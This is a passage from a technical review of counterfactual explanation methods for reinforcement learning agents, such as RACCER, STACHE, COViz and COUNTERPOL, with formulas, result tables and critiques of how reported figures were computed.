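An adversarial example is an input with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a network to misclassify it. Such changes explain very little. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that adversarial examples and counterfactuals can come from the same optimisation problem, essentially the one that Wachter and colleagues solve for a refused loan applicant. That problem doesn't require the change to mean anything to a person. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) raises the question of why, if the procedures are formally the same, one kind of result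 seems to explain something and the other does not.

If we let the toy agent's $b$ take values between 0 and 1, the smallest change that makes the agent dodge at $d=1$ is to set $b$ to one third, which brings the score down to exactly 0. This is a smaller change than moving the alien or adding a whole bullet. On a screen, it would look like a faint smear where a bullet might be. A third of a bullet is enough to change the output of the agent's formula, but the game never draws one, so we learn little from this about how the agent plays.

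Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals in two ways. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A counterfactual must also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough to serve its purpose. Misclassification is hard to apply as a test to agents because nobody has labelled the right action for each frame. A rough substitute is to ask whether a person comparing the two frames could point to the change that changed the agent's action. They could if a ghost has vanished and the agent now takes the short route, but not if the frames look the same and the agent turns around.

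Counterfactual methods usually guard against producing adversarial examples by requiring the altered input to be realistic. Research on adversarial examples rarely requires this, as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) observes. *FiRe* also describes ACE, which starts from an adversarial search and uses a diffusion model to turn the result into a more meaningful change. But realism alone isn't enough, because *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate altered inputs that make an agent perform worse.

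Huber's own numbers give some reason for concern. For the first Ms. Pac-Man agent, GANterfactual-RL changed 27% of the colour values, but the average change over the whole frame was only 0.3% of the range, or an average of about 3 steps out of 255 for each changed value. Since that average includes any objects the generator moved or erased, most of the other changes must be too faint to notice. The reconstruction loss may encourage these faint changes, because if the generator erases a ghost, it must later put the ghost back in the same place, and a faint trace in the edited frame would help.

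Nobody knows whether those faint changes affect the agent. Undoing every change below some threshold and running the agent again would be an easy way to check. GANterfactual-RL probably has some protection, because its generator trains against $D_{cls}$, and a change that fools $D_{cls}$ may not fool the agent. SAFE-RL's generator trains against the agent directly, as an attacker's would. This should help validity, but it also makes a high validity score less reassuring.

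### Frames that no game state produced

Atrey and colleagues objected to blurs and masks because these change the pixels without changing the game state. The same objection seems to apply to a generated frame, since no game state produced it.

How serious this objection is depends on the frame. If the frame matches, pixel for pixel, one that the game could draw, its origin makes no difference, because the network receives the same numbers as it would in play and responds in the same way. If the frame contains two submarines, the objection applies in full. Most generated frames probably lie in between, with plausibly arranged objects and some smears.

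Generated frames also tend to change several things at once, which Atrey and colleagues would call a fat-hand intervention. In a Pong example from Samadi and colleagues, Olson's method added a second paddle, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. If the agent then moves the other way, any of these changes could be the reason.

Generated frames have an advantage over saliency maps because they propose a specific change that can be tested, whereas a bright patch leaves the reader to guess what kind of change would matter there. The best test would be to rebuild the scene in an editable game such as Toybox, move or delete the objects that differ between the original and generated frames, have the game draw the result along with the three frames leading up to it, and run the agent. If the agent still takes the intended action, the visible change is enough to explain the switch,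 and undoing the edits one at a time would show which of them matter. If it goes back to its original action, the smears, faint changes or missing motion were responsible. Huber and colleagues and Samadi and colleagues measured validity by feeding the generated frames directly to the agent, so their results can't distinguish between these cases.

A frame with two submarines would fail at the first step because the game cannot draw it. The game can draw any frame that passes, but the agent may still be unable to reach that frame from the query state.

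## Counterfactual states that the agent could actually reach

Measures like proximity and sparsity can mislead when used to explain an agent, because they compare the features of two states and ignore how many actions lie between them. Gajcin showed this with a chess example in the AIhub interview. If someone asks in what position the best move would have been to move a certain piece from c4 to c8, a program might answer with a position that looks much like the one on the board, although no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other.

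Conversely, a state can look very different from the query state and still be one action away, for instance because the other cars on a road have moved.

A refused loan applicant wants a change that she can actually make, but explaining a Pac-Man agent's play doesn't involve advising the agent, so the need for reachable counterfactuals is less obvious. One reason to require them is that users will watch the agent play only in reachable states. Another is that the agent's response to an impossible state, like its response to a painted-over frame, may be poor evidence of how it plays. That response is still a fact about the network, so whether a counterfactual has to be reachable depends on whether the user wants to predict the agent's play or learn the rule behind it.

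### Three costs

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, built a search method around reachability. RACCER doesn't edit the query state $x$. It looks for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from $x$ to a state $x'$ in which the agent takes the intended action $a'$. Each sequence has three costs:

$$R = \text{len}(A), \qquad F = 1 - \prod_{i} p(a_i \mid x_i), \qquad S = 1 - P\bigl[\pi(x') = a' \mid x' = A(x)\bigr]$$

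- $R$ is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- $F$ is the unlikelihood of the path. It is low if the agent itself would probably take these actions. (Gajcin and Dusparic call it "fidelity".)
- $S$ is the uncertainty of the outcome. If chance plays a part in the game, the same actions can lead to different states, and $S$ is the probability of ending in one where the agent doesn't choose $a'$.

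The 2023 paper gives a second definition of $S$ when explaining how to estimate it from repeated simulations. This definition makes $S$ the share of runs that succeed, so minimising it would favour unreliable paths. The conference version, *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), corrects the second formula and leaves the results unchanged.

The path's unlikelihood also needs care because it depends on the scale of the rewards. A DQN has no action probabilities, so RACCER computes them by applying a softmax to the Q-values. At $d=1$, $b=0$, this gives the toy agent a 0.73 probability of shooting. Multiplying all its Q-values by 10 raises that probability to more than 0.999, although the agent behaves exactly as before.

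The three costs add up to a weighted loss:

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

In an invented case with equal weights of 1 and a limit of five actions, a driving agent stays in its lane, and someone asks why it didn't change lanes. Speeding up once would bring it level with a gap, but another car usually fills the gap first, so the agent changes lanes in only 40% of runs. Slowing down twice would bring it level with a gap that tends to stay open, and it then changes lanes in 90% of runs.

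| Path | Length | Unlikelihood | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up once | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Slow down twice | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

RACCER picks the longer path because it is more reliable. It would pick the shorter one only if length counted more than two and a half times as much as each of the other costs. With the reversed definition of $S$, the totals would be 0.9 and 1.6, and RACCER would pick the gap that usually closes.

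Long paths are also penalized twice, once through $R$ and once through $F$, because the product shrinks with every action. Five actions that each have a probability of 0.8 give a path probability of only 0.33.

### Growing a tree of possible futures

Trying every sequence of actions is out of the question for all but the shortest paths. With six actions to choose from, there are 7,776 sequences of length five and about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ of length 20, which is the limit that Gajcin and Dusparic set. RACCER therefore grows a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions, and spends its effort on the promising parts:

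1. Starting from the query state, follow the best-looking branches down to a state that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Try every action from there, sampling from the possible results if chance plays a part.
3. Score each new state with $L$, replaying its path ten times to estimate $S$.
4. Pass the scores back up the tree, so that they influence which branches the next round follows.

After 300 rounds, RACCER discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose $a'$ and returns the cheapest of the rest. In step 1, it picks the branch at node $n$ by a standard formula called UCT:

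$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left\{ v(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}} \right\}$$

Here $v(n,a)$ is the average score of the states that action $a$ has led to from $n$, $N(n)$ counts the visits to $n$, and $N(n,a)$ counts how often the search tried $a$ there. The second term, scaled by the constant $C$, is large for actions the search has rarely tried. UCT maximizes the score, whereas $L$ is a cost to be minimized, so one of them has to change sign. Gajcin and Dusparic list all three weights as −1, which reverses the sign of $L$, but their written procedure still ends by choosing the state with the smallest score. Taken literally, this would return the state with the highest cost, though presumably the program doesn't do this.

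### Results on two small grids

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on two small tasks, using fully trained DQN agents. GANterfactual-RL's generator modifies a state without using information about actions. In Stochastic GridWorld, a 5 by 5 grid, the agent has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column with nothing in between. Trees and walls block the way, and the agent can chop them down, but they may come back. In Frozen Lake, the agent walks to a goal across a grid with icy squares, where a move sometimes fails.

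| | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a result (%) | 100 | 75.4 | 100 | 80.75 |
| Realistic states (%) | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Length (scaled) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

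RACCER leads partly because it returns only states that it has reached in the game and in which the agent chose the intended action, which guarantees perfect scores for realism and validity. A fairer comparison discards GANterfactual-RL's failures as well. RACCER still leads, answering 75% of the questions in GridWorld and 81% in Frozen Lake, compared with 58% and 46% for GANterfactual-RL.

The last three rows need similar caution. GANterfactual-RL produces no path, so Gajcin and Dusparic grew a tree from the query state and looked for the generated state in it. If they didn't find it, they gave it the worst possible score, 1, for all three costs. Scores so close to 1 mean that they hardly ever found it. Some of these states may have been reachable by paths outside the tree, but probably not many in grids this small.

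RACCER's paths are short, about three actions assuming the scale runs up to the limit of 20, but they are not very likely. This is hard to avoid, because an agent often has to act differently on the way to a state where it acts differently. Suppose that dodging moves the toy agent's ship one column away from the alien. One dodge then takes the ship from $d=1$, where the agent shoots, to $d=2$, where it dodges. But at $d=1$ the agent would dodge with a probability of only 0.27, so the path's unlikelihood is 0.73.

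The term $F$ penalises rarely visited situations, where an agent's faults may lie, so it may also steer the search away from the most useful counterfactuals.

RACCER found no counterfactual for 123 of the 500 questions in GridWorld. In 80 of these, Gajcin and Dusparic found that a well-trained agent would never take the action. If the dragon is in the rightmost column, for example, the agent never needs to go left. The other 43, or 8.6% of all questions, were real misses. In Frozen Lake, RACCER failed on 77 of 400 questions, and in all but five of these the agent would never take the action. Five out of 400 is 1.25%, not the 0.0125% that they print. An empty result can mean that the agent would never take the action or that 300 rounds of search were too few, and a user can't tell which.

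Gajcin and Dusparic then repeated the test on agents with a tenth of the training. These agents act partly at random, so the sets of states that GANterfactual-RL learns to translate between are harder to tell apart. GANterfactual-RL's share of realistic states in GridWorld fell from 76% to 47%, and its validity in Frozen Lake fell from 0.46 to 0.2, which is what picking one of five actions at random would give. RACCER's costs stayed about the same, and they conclude that it did about as well as before, but the share of questions it answered in Frozen Lake fell from 81% to 43.5%.

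### Searching forward and revising the past

RACCER finds only future paths, of the form "if these things happen next, the agent will brake". After an accident, people usually ask instead what would have had to go differently for the agent to brake. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) calls these two kinds of explanation forward and backward counterfactuals, and adds two variants to the original tree search. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the query state. RACCER-Rewind returns to a state several steps earlier and looks for another course of play from there.

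Rewind counts only the actions from the point where the two sequences first differ. If the agent went right, right, up, up, right, and the alternative is right, right, up, left, up, the two differ from the fourth action on, so the distance is 2.

This is close to Pearl's kind of counterfactual, except that Rewind simulates new random events instead of reusing the recorded ones. Its answer may therefore depend on different random events as well as different actions. In a farming task, for instance, the agent might have watered less if the weather had been wetter.

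Both variants replace the tree with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that combines and mutates a population of 24 action sequences and keeps the best, for 25 generations. It needs no weights, because a sequence ranks highest if no other is at least as good on all three objectives and better on one. Among sequences of similar rank, it keeps the more varied ones. One question can therefore have several counterfactuals, such as a short unreliable path and a long reliable one. Gajcin also replaced the product in $F$ with an average probability, so that long paths aren't penalised twice. But an average can hide an unlikely step. Two actions with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 average 0.5, though the agent would almost never take both.

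She tested the variants with a limit of five actions on versions of the two grids and on two larger tasks, driving on a three-lane highway and growing a tomato plant. For likelihood and certainty in this table, higher is better:

| Task | Method | Questions answered (%) | Path likelihood | Outcome certainty | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Tree search | 80.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 26.9 |
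| | Rewind | 71.4 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 3.3 |
| | Advance | 81.4 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| GridWorld | Tree search | 84.7 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 44.3 |
| | Rewind | 74.0 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 6.8 |
| | Advance | 79.8 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 6.3 |
| Highway | Rewind | 100 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 452 |
| | Advance | 100 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 497 |
| Farm | Rewind | 35.3 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 83.6 |
| | Advance | 32.3 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 98.8 |

The tree search was not used on the larger tasks because a single counterfactual there could take an hour. The evolutionary variants are faster but still take several minutes per question, which is slow for someone watching a replay. The time depends mostly on how long the simulator takes to compute the weather or the traffic.

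The farm counterfactuals are also unreliable. Repeating the actions that led to them produced the intended choice only about a quarter of the time, so a statement such as "If you do this, the agent will harvest" would usually be false. They all still count as valid, because the agent chose the intended action in the simulation that produced them.

In the two grids, Gajcin also searched for paths to the states that GANterfactual-RL generated and found a path in fewer than 5% of cases. This supports the original objection more directly than the 2023 scores do, though the search was limited to five actions, which is strict.

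### Bike sharing

The 2026 paper *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* presents EARL, a software library that provides a single interface to GANterfactual-RL and the three RACCER methods. Its test case is a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. A PPO agent receives 38 numbers, such as the bikes at each station and the weather, and decides how many bikes to move and from which station to which. It loses 100 points for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike it moves.

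The researchers chose 100 states in which the agent's best action was much better than its worst. Here, GANterfactual-RL works on lists of numbers instead of images.

| | GANterfactual-RL | Tree search | Advance | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (%) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Plausible states (%) | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training time (seconds) | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time per question (seconds) | 0.00073 | 191.2 | 34.8 | 70.7 |
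| Proximity (higher is better) | 0.5671 | 0.5567 | 0.5666 | 0.5596 |
| Share of features changed | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

GANterfactual-RL needs about 14 hours of training and then generates each explanation in under a millisecond. Including training, it takes less total time than Advance after about 1,400 explanations, and less than the tree search after about 260. A company that wants an explanation for every decision might therefore prefer GANterfactual-RL, while an investigator with a handful of odd decisions would do better with RACCER.

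The researchers write that the tree search did slightly better than the other methods on proximity, but in their own table it has the lowest value and GANterfactual-RL the highest. The gap is only 0.01, so proximity doesn't seem to separate the methods. The share of changed features does, but the tree search still changed about 12 of the 38 numbers on average, and Rewind about 23. When 23 features differ, a reader can't tell which of them mattered to the agent's choice. Following the game's rules guarantees that a state is possible, but many other things change as time passes along the path to it.

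Two of the other scores are easier to achieve than they seem. Because there were so many combinations of stations and bikes, the researchers accepted any change of action as a counterfactual, even sending six bikes instead of seven, which helps to explain the 99%. They counted a state as plausible if no station held, lent or lacked more bikes than it had room for. A state could pass these checks and still never occur, so the 82% may overstate how well GANterfactual-RL performs. Advance and Rewind returned only one counterfactual per question here, although Gajcin designed them to return several.

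### The need for a simulator

RACCER has to try many actions from the same situation, so it needs an environment that it can reset to any point. The Atari games in Toybox already allow this, but the bike-sharing simulation needed an added function. A hospital patient or a real road can't be reset. One could train a model of the environment and search in that, but the paths would be only as reliable as the model.

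Even with a good simulator, five actions may cover too little of the game. An Atari agent that chooses on every fourth frame acts about 15 times a second, so five actions last a third of a second. That may be long enough to avoid a ghost but too short to show why the agent is heading for one side of the maze. Allowing more actions makes the search much larger.

### Searching nearby states exactly

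A search that gives up reachability needs no simulator. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, describe one that only asks the agent what it would do in a given state. It requires a state made of separate variables, and measures distance by

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in C} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

where $N$ contains the numerical variables, such as coordinates, and $C$ the categorical ones, such as colours. Moving one square costs 1, and so does replacing any colour with any other. From the query state, STACHE checks all states at distance 1 and continues outwards from those in which the agent's action stays the same. It returns two things:

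- The robustness region is the set of states that it can get to by single changes without the action ever changing.
- The minimal counterfactuals are all the states at the smallest distance at which the action does change.

For the toy agent at $d=1$, $b=0$, the robustness region contains the three states in which the agent shoots. The minimal counterfactuals are $d=2$, $b=0$ and $d=1$, $b=1$. STACHE returns both, whereas GANterfactual-RL would generate only one.

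Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on two tasks. In Taxi, a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and takes them to another. In one query state of a fully trained DQN, the taxi is at the passenger's landmark and the agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region has three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changes the action, as it should. In another query state, the taxi still has to drive to the passenger, and the region has 125 states. Halfway through training, the region for that state had only one state, and the agent was driving the wrong way.

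The size of a region therefore has no fixed meaning. Elashkin and Grumberg take a small region as a sign of precision when the agent picks up a passenger and of confusion when it drives, which they can do because they know the right action in each case. In their second task, an empty room in the MiniGrid collection, they call a region of two states brittle. But many routes through an empty room are equally short, so an agent that turns one square earlier or later isn't necessarily making a mistake.

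Taxi also shows what can happen when counterfactual states don't have to be reachable. Only 404 of its 500 states can occur. In the pickup example, the region contains only three of the four possible destinations, so the agent must do something else for the fourth. In that case the passenger is probably already at the destination. The ride would then be over and the agent would never have to choose an action, so the action it gives for that state is not evidence of how it drives.

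STACHE is exact, but the number of states it must check grows quickly with distance. A shortened version stops at the first distance with a counterfactual, which helps only if that distance is small. A DQN's input has 28,224 pixels, so a frame stack has up to 56,448 neighbours that differ by one shade of grey in one pixel, and about 1.6 billion at distance 2. Any neighbour that changed the agent's action would be an adversarial example. Searching over the game state in Toybox instead would leave far fewer neighbours, such as states with an enemy one step to the left or a brick missing, and the game could render each one for the agent.

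## Comparing the chosen action with alternative actions, trajectories and policies

An investigator can keep the situation fixed, make the agent do something else and see what happens, instead of changing the situation until the agent acts differently. Suppose a driving agent stays in its lane behind a slow lorry. A rollout, which runs the simulator forward from a forced lane change, shows what would have followed. The alternative can replace one action, several actions or the whole policy.

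### Turning a question into a policy

Suppose an agent crosses a grid by going up and then right, and a user asks why it didn't go right until it hit a wall and then up. The user's alternative is called the foil. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) turn the foil into a second policy, simulate both it and the agent's own policy, and report how the results differ. Their example grid contains traps, a forest and a monster that moves towards the agent.

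They don't force the agent to follow the foil exactly. They add a bonus $Q_I$ to the learned Q-values $Q_t$:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a), \qquad w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

The bonus should make the agent choose the foil's actions near the query state. The weight $w$ shrinks the bonus as the distance $d$ from the query state grows, and $\sigma$ sets how far the foil extends. At a distance of $3\sigma$ the weight is about 0.0001, so the agent follows its own policy again.

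The published formula for the bonus seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies $w$ by the immediate reward of the foil's action minus that of the agent's action. If the foil's action earns less, the bonus is negative and makes the agent even less likely to take it. Reversing the sign wouldn't be enough, because two moves onto plain squares earn the same immediate reward even if one leads towards the monster. The bonus has to make up the difference in Q-values, which includes later rewards.

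The method simulates both policies, then uses trained classifiers to translate each step into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap". The explanation lists either what happens on the agent's path but not on the foil's, or everything that happens on only one of the two paths.

Such a list can leave out important differences. If both routes cross the forest, the explanation doesn't mention the forest, even if one route spends a single step there and the other ten. Van der Waa and colleagues also suggest simulating only the most likely next state when outcomes are random, which can hide risks. If the monster has a 20% chance of catching the agent at each of five steps, the simulation shows the agent escaping every time, even though the agent has a 67% chance of being caught along the way.

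Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people example explanations for the grid and found that most preferred explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. This preference doesn't show that people understood the agent better, and the method was not tested on a complex task. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found that complete explanations of a policy were generally more effective than contrastive ones of the same or larger size, perhaps because readers of a contrastive explanation must keep a second policy in mind.

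### Two outcomes side by side

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that changes only one action. At every step of a simulated drive, COViz saves the situation, forces the agent's second-best action and then lets the agent follow its policy. This alternative run lasts seven steps. COViz then reloads the saved situation and continues with the action the agent chose. In the resulting video, a red rectangle separates from the agent's car and shows where the car would have gone.

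The program can make such a video for every step, so it needs a way to pick the most important ones. Amitai and colleagues score each situation by

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \bigl|V(s^p_{i+k}) - V(s^q_{i+k})\bigr|$$

where $k=7$, $s^p$ and $s^q$ are the last states of the real and alternative runs, and $V$ is the agent's own estimate of the state value. The score ignores rewards earned on the way. One of their agents gets 8 points for changing lanes. If it changes lanes in the real run but not in the alternative, and both runs end in equally good positions, the score is 0.

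Amitai and colleagues also tried picking situations with a large gap between the Q-values of the actions. There the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that it did so right after the forced action, and the two runs looked almost identical. A small visible difference may therefore show only that the agent could easily undo one bad action, not that the choice was unimportant. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

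### A better sequence of actions

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for a sequence of actions that differs from the original in at most $k$ actions and would have led to a better outcome. This explains how the outcome came about, but not why the decision maker chose those actions. The decision maker need not be a program, and in their main example it is a therapist.

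They use counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, which require an assumption about how chance works. Theirs is the Gumbel-Max model:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\{\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s}\}$$

Each possible next state $s$ gets a random draw $U_{t,s}$, and the state with the highest total occurs. The program samples draws that fit what happened, then reuses them to simulate a different action.

Suppose therapy A helps half of all patients, and one patient improved after it. If therapy B helps 70% of patients, the model implies that this patient would certainly have improved with B. If B helps only 30%, the probability is 60%, because the model assumes that everyone B helps is among the half that A helps. Simulating the patient again from scratch would give 70% and 30%. Other models fit the same success rates but assume less overlap between the people A helps and the people B helps. Data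 on who improved can't show which model is right, because nobody can receive both therapies at the same time.

To find the best sequence, Tsirtsis and colleagues work backwards from the end. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with $c$ changes left. If $a$ is the original action at that step, then

$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Bigl(R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a' \neq a}\Bigl[R(s,a') + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a')\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

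where $P_\tau$ is the transition probability given what really happened. The left side of the outer maximum keeps the original action. The right side changes it and uses up one change. Because the program stores each $h$ and reuses it, the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps and the number of changes allowed.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to 73 patients with depression, each of whom had 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 discussion themes. Changing up to three actions improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. For a patient with an average reward of 3 per session over 20 sessions, a 3% improvement means being one severity level lower for about two sessions. They conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal.

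For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The program recommended replacing some sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on activity, especially when the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible. But the evidence is weak, because at most 1,460 sessions were spread across 55 combinations of severity and theme. Therapists also chose the themes, so a theme may appear to work well because they used it with patients who were already likely to improve.

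Counting changed actions doesn't work for something like an insulin dose, where even a tiny adjustment would count as a change. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the relative size of the changes instead:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. The aim is to find the trajectory with the smallest $D$ that earns a higher total reward $G$ than the original. In practice, they train a new policy to maximise $G - \lambda D$, using TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and subtract the penalty at the end of each run. This differs slightly from the original aim, because the policy will keep changing the actions as long as the extra reward is greater than the penalty. A variant lets the user fix the actions in certain states, for example to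 follow a doctor's instructions when blood sugar is low.

In one simulated hour of diabetes treatment, with a dose every three minutes, the original reward was 12.8. The best of three alternatives had a reward of 13.7 and $D = 1.13$, an average change of about 6% per dose.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method in Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. They generated ten alternatives for each test trajectory. At least one of them earned a higher reward in 81% of cases, compared with 61% when they reran the old policy. The figure was only 31% with both engine controls fixed at zero whenever the craft was barely moving sideways.

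The 61% is a reason to interpret the other results cautiously. Unlike Tsirtsis and colleagues, Dong and colleagues don't hold the random events fixed, so a better result may be partly luck. The Lunar Lander policy had also trained for only 3,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the diabetes policy, so it was probably easy to improve on.

### Trajectories whose deviations do worse

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, try to explain a whole trajectory by showing that departures from it do worse. They first give each trajectory $\tau$ an importance score:

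$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \Bigl(\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')\Bigr)\left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

The difference in Q-values is large when the choice of action matters a lot, and the ratio of state values is meant to measure how close the agent is to its goal. Clifford and colleagues take the highest-scoring trajectories and keep the one with the best outcome. At each state along it, they force the agent to take an action other than the original, then let it continue with its policy.

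They tested this on trajectories collected throughout training, which included both good and bad play. In Lunar Lander, the five highest-scoring trajectories had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. Those ranked highest by Q-value difference alone had a reward of 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing up to a given height, the number of steps fell only from 70.0 to 68.8. In both tasks, every deviation from the selected trajectory did worse, whereas some deviations from the trajectory selected by Q-value difference did better.

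In Acrobot, the agent loses a point at each step until it succeeds, so accurate state values are strongly negative at the start and close to zero near the goal. The ratio is therefore largest when the agent is far from the goal, so it doesn't measure how close the agent is.

The selection also makes the result less surprising, because a trajectory with one of the best outcomes in a mixed collection is hard to improve on, however someone found it. Clifford and colleagues don't compare their score with simply sorting the trajectories by reward. They treat a deviation that does better as a sign of a badly chosen trajectory, but it is also evidence that the agent made a mistake, which someone deciding whether to trust the agent needs to know. They acknowledge that the method offers less insight into fully trained agents, whose trajectories are nearly all equally good.

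### Was the outcome the reason?

Even a perfect simulator can't establish why an agent chose an action. Suppose the toy game also has falling rocks, which the agent has no input for. At $d=3$, $b=0$ it dodges just as a rock is about to land on the ship. In a rollout where it shoots instead, the rock destroys the ship. A viewer would conclude that the agent dodged to avoid the rock, but it would have dodged anyway, because its score is −1 with or without a rock.

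Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that COViz doesn't directly answer why an agent acted as it did and leaves users to infer its preferences. Atrey and colleagues criticised the same kind of inference in work on saliency maps, although COViz users base theirs on a video of the consequences. In both cases, the inference can be tested by changing the game state. If we remove the rock and the agent still dodges, the rock wasn't necessary for its choice.

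The rollout could still help to explain the agent's training. If the toy agent had learned by trial and error, and rocks often fell when the alien was three columns away, training might have favoured dodging at that distance because of the rocks, even though the agent couldn't detect them. An investigator would have to train another agent without rocks and compare the two to show this, because one rollout from a finished agent isn't enough.

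If an agent acts on Q-values, those values provide some evidence of why it chose an action. Amitai and colleagues combined COViz with reward decomposition, in which the network has a separate output for each type of reward. Their agents had outputs for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. If the chosen action has the highest Q-value mainly because of the speed output, the forecast for speed contributed to the choice, whatever happens in the rollout. But this doesn't show which part of the situation produced the forecast. Collisions had no separate output, so a user couldn't tell directly whether the agent was avoiding a crash. In user studies, people did better with both explanations than with either alone.

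### The smallest change to a policy

COUNTERPOL, introduced by Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, changes the policy itself. Given a policy $\pi_0$, it looks for the most similar policy that would achieve a chosen average return:

$$\pi_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_\pi\; |J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}| + k\,D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

$J_\pi$ is the average return of policy $\pi$, and the Kullback–Leibler term penalises differences in action probabilities. The target can be higher or lower than the current return. The program plays some games with the current policy, estimates how to change the network's weights to reduce the total, makes a small update and repeats until the return is close enough to the target.

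The penalty can keep the policy from reaching a distant target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace $\pi_0$ in the formula with the latest policy after every few updates. This lets the policy move as far as it needs to, but the penalty no longer measures the distance from the original policy, so the total change may not be the smallest possible.

Their results for CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, give some reason to doubt that it is. The table shows how many times the program had to replace the reference policy, on average over three runs:

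| Original return | Target 50 | Target 250 | Target 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235.6 | 278 | 10 | 303 |
| 368.2 | 108 | 1,340 | 69 |
| 500.0 | 833 | 721 | 557 |

The average return ended within 7 points of the target in every case. Deshmukh and colleagues report that closer targets took fewer replacements, but from a return of 368, the program needed 1,340 replacements to reach 250 and only 108 to reach 50. The number of replacements doesn't measure how far the final policy is from the original, but needing so many makes it hard to assume that the final policy is the nearest one. The table doesn't include that distance.

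They also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, COUNTERPOL is equivalent to trust-region training, which improves a policy in steps of limited size. The absolute value in the formula then becomes $R_{\text{target}} - J_\pi$, so minimising the total means maximising $J_\pi - k\,D_{KL}$. In that case, the explanation is the policy the agent would reach with more training of this kind.

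In Lunar Lander, Deshmukh and colleagues started from a partly trained policy with an average return of 50. Under this policy, the craft descended slowly at first, then fell quickly and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, it descended more evenly and landed between the flags. With a target return of 0, it started fast, fell freely and landed outside the flags. These comparisons show what better and worse versions of the policy look like, but they don't show how much the descent and the landing place each contributed to the return, because both changed together. They also don't explain why the craft fell quickly halfway down under the original policy.

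### From a target return to a named behaviour

A user may care more about a particular habit, such as driving too close to the car ahead, than about the total return. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function $m(\pi)$ that assigns a policy a number, with higher numbers meaning more of the behaviour. For tailgating, they suggest taking situations in which another car is close ahead and averaging the probability that the agent does anything other than slow down. This measure would wrongly count changing lanes to avoid the other car as tailgating.

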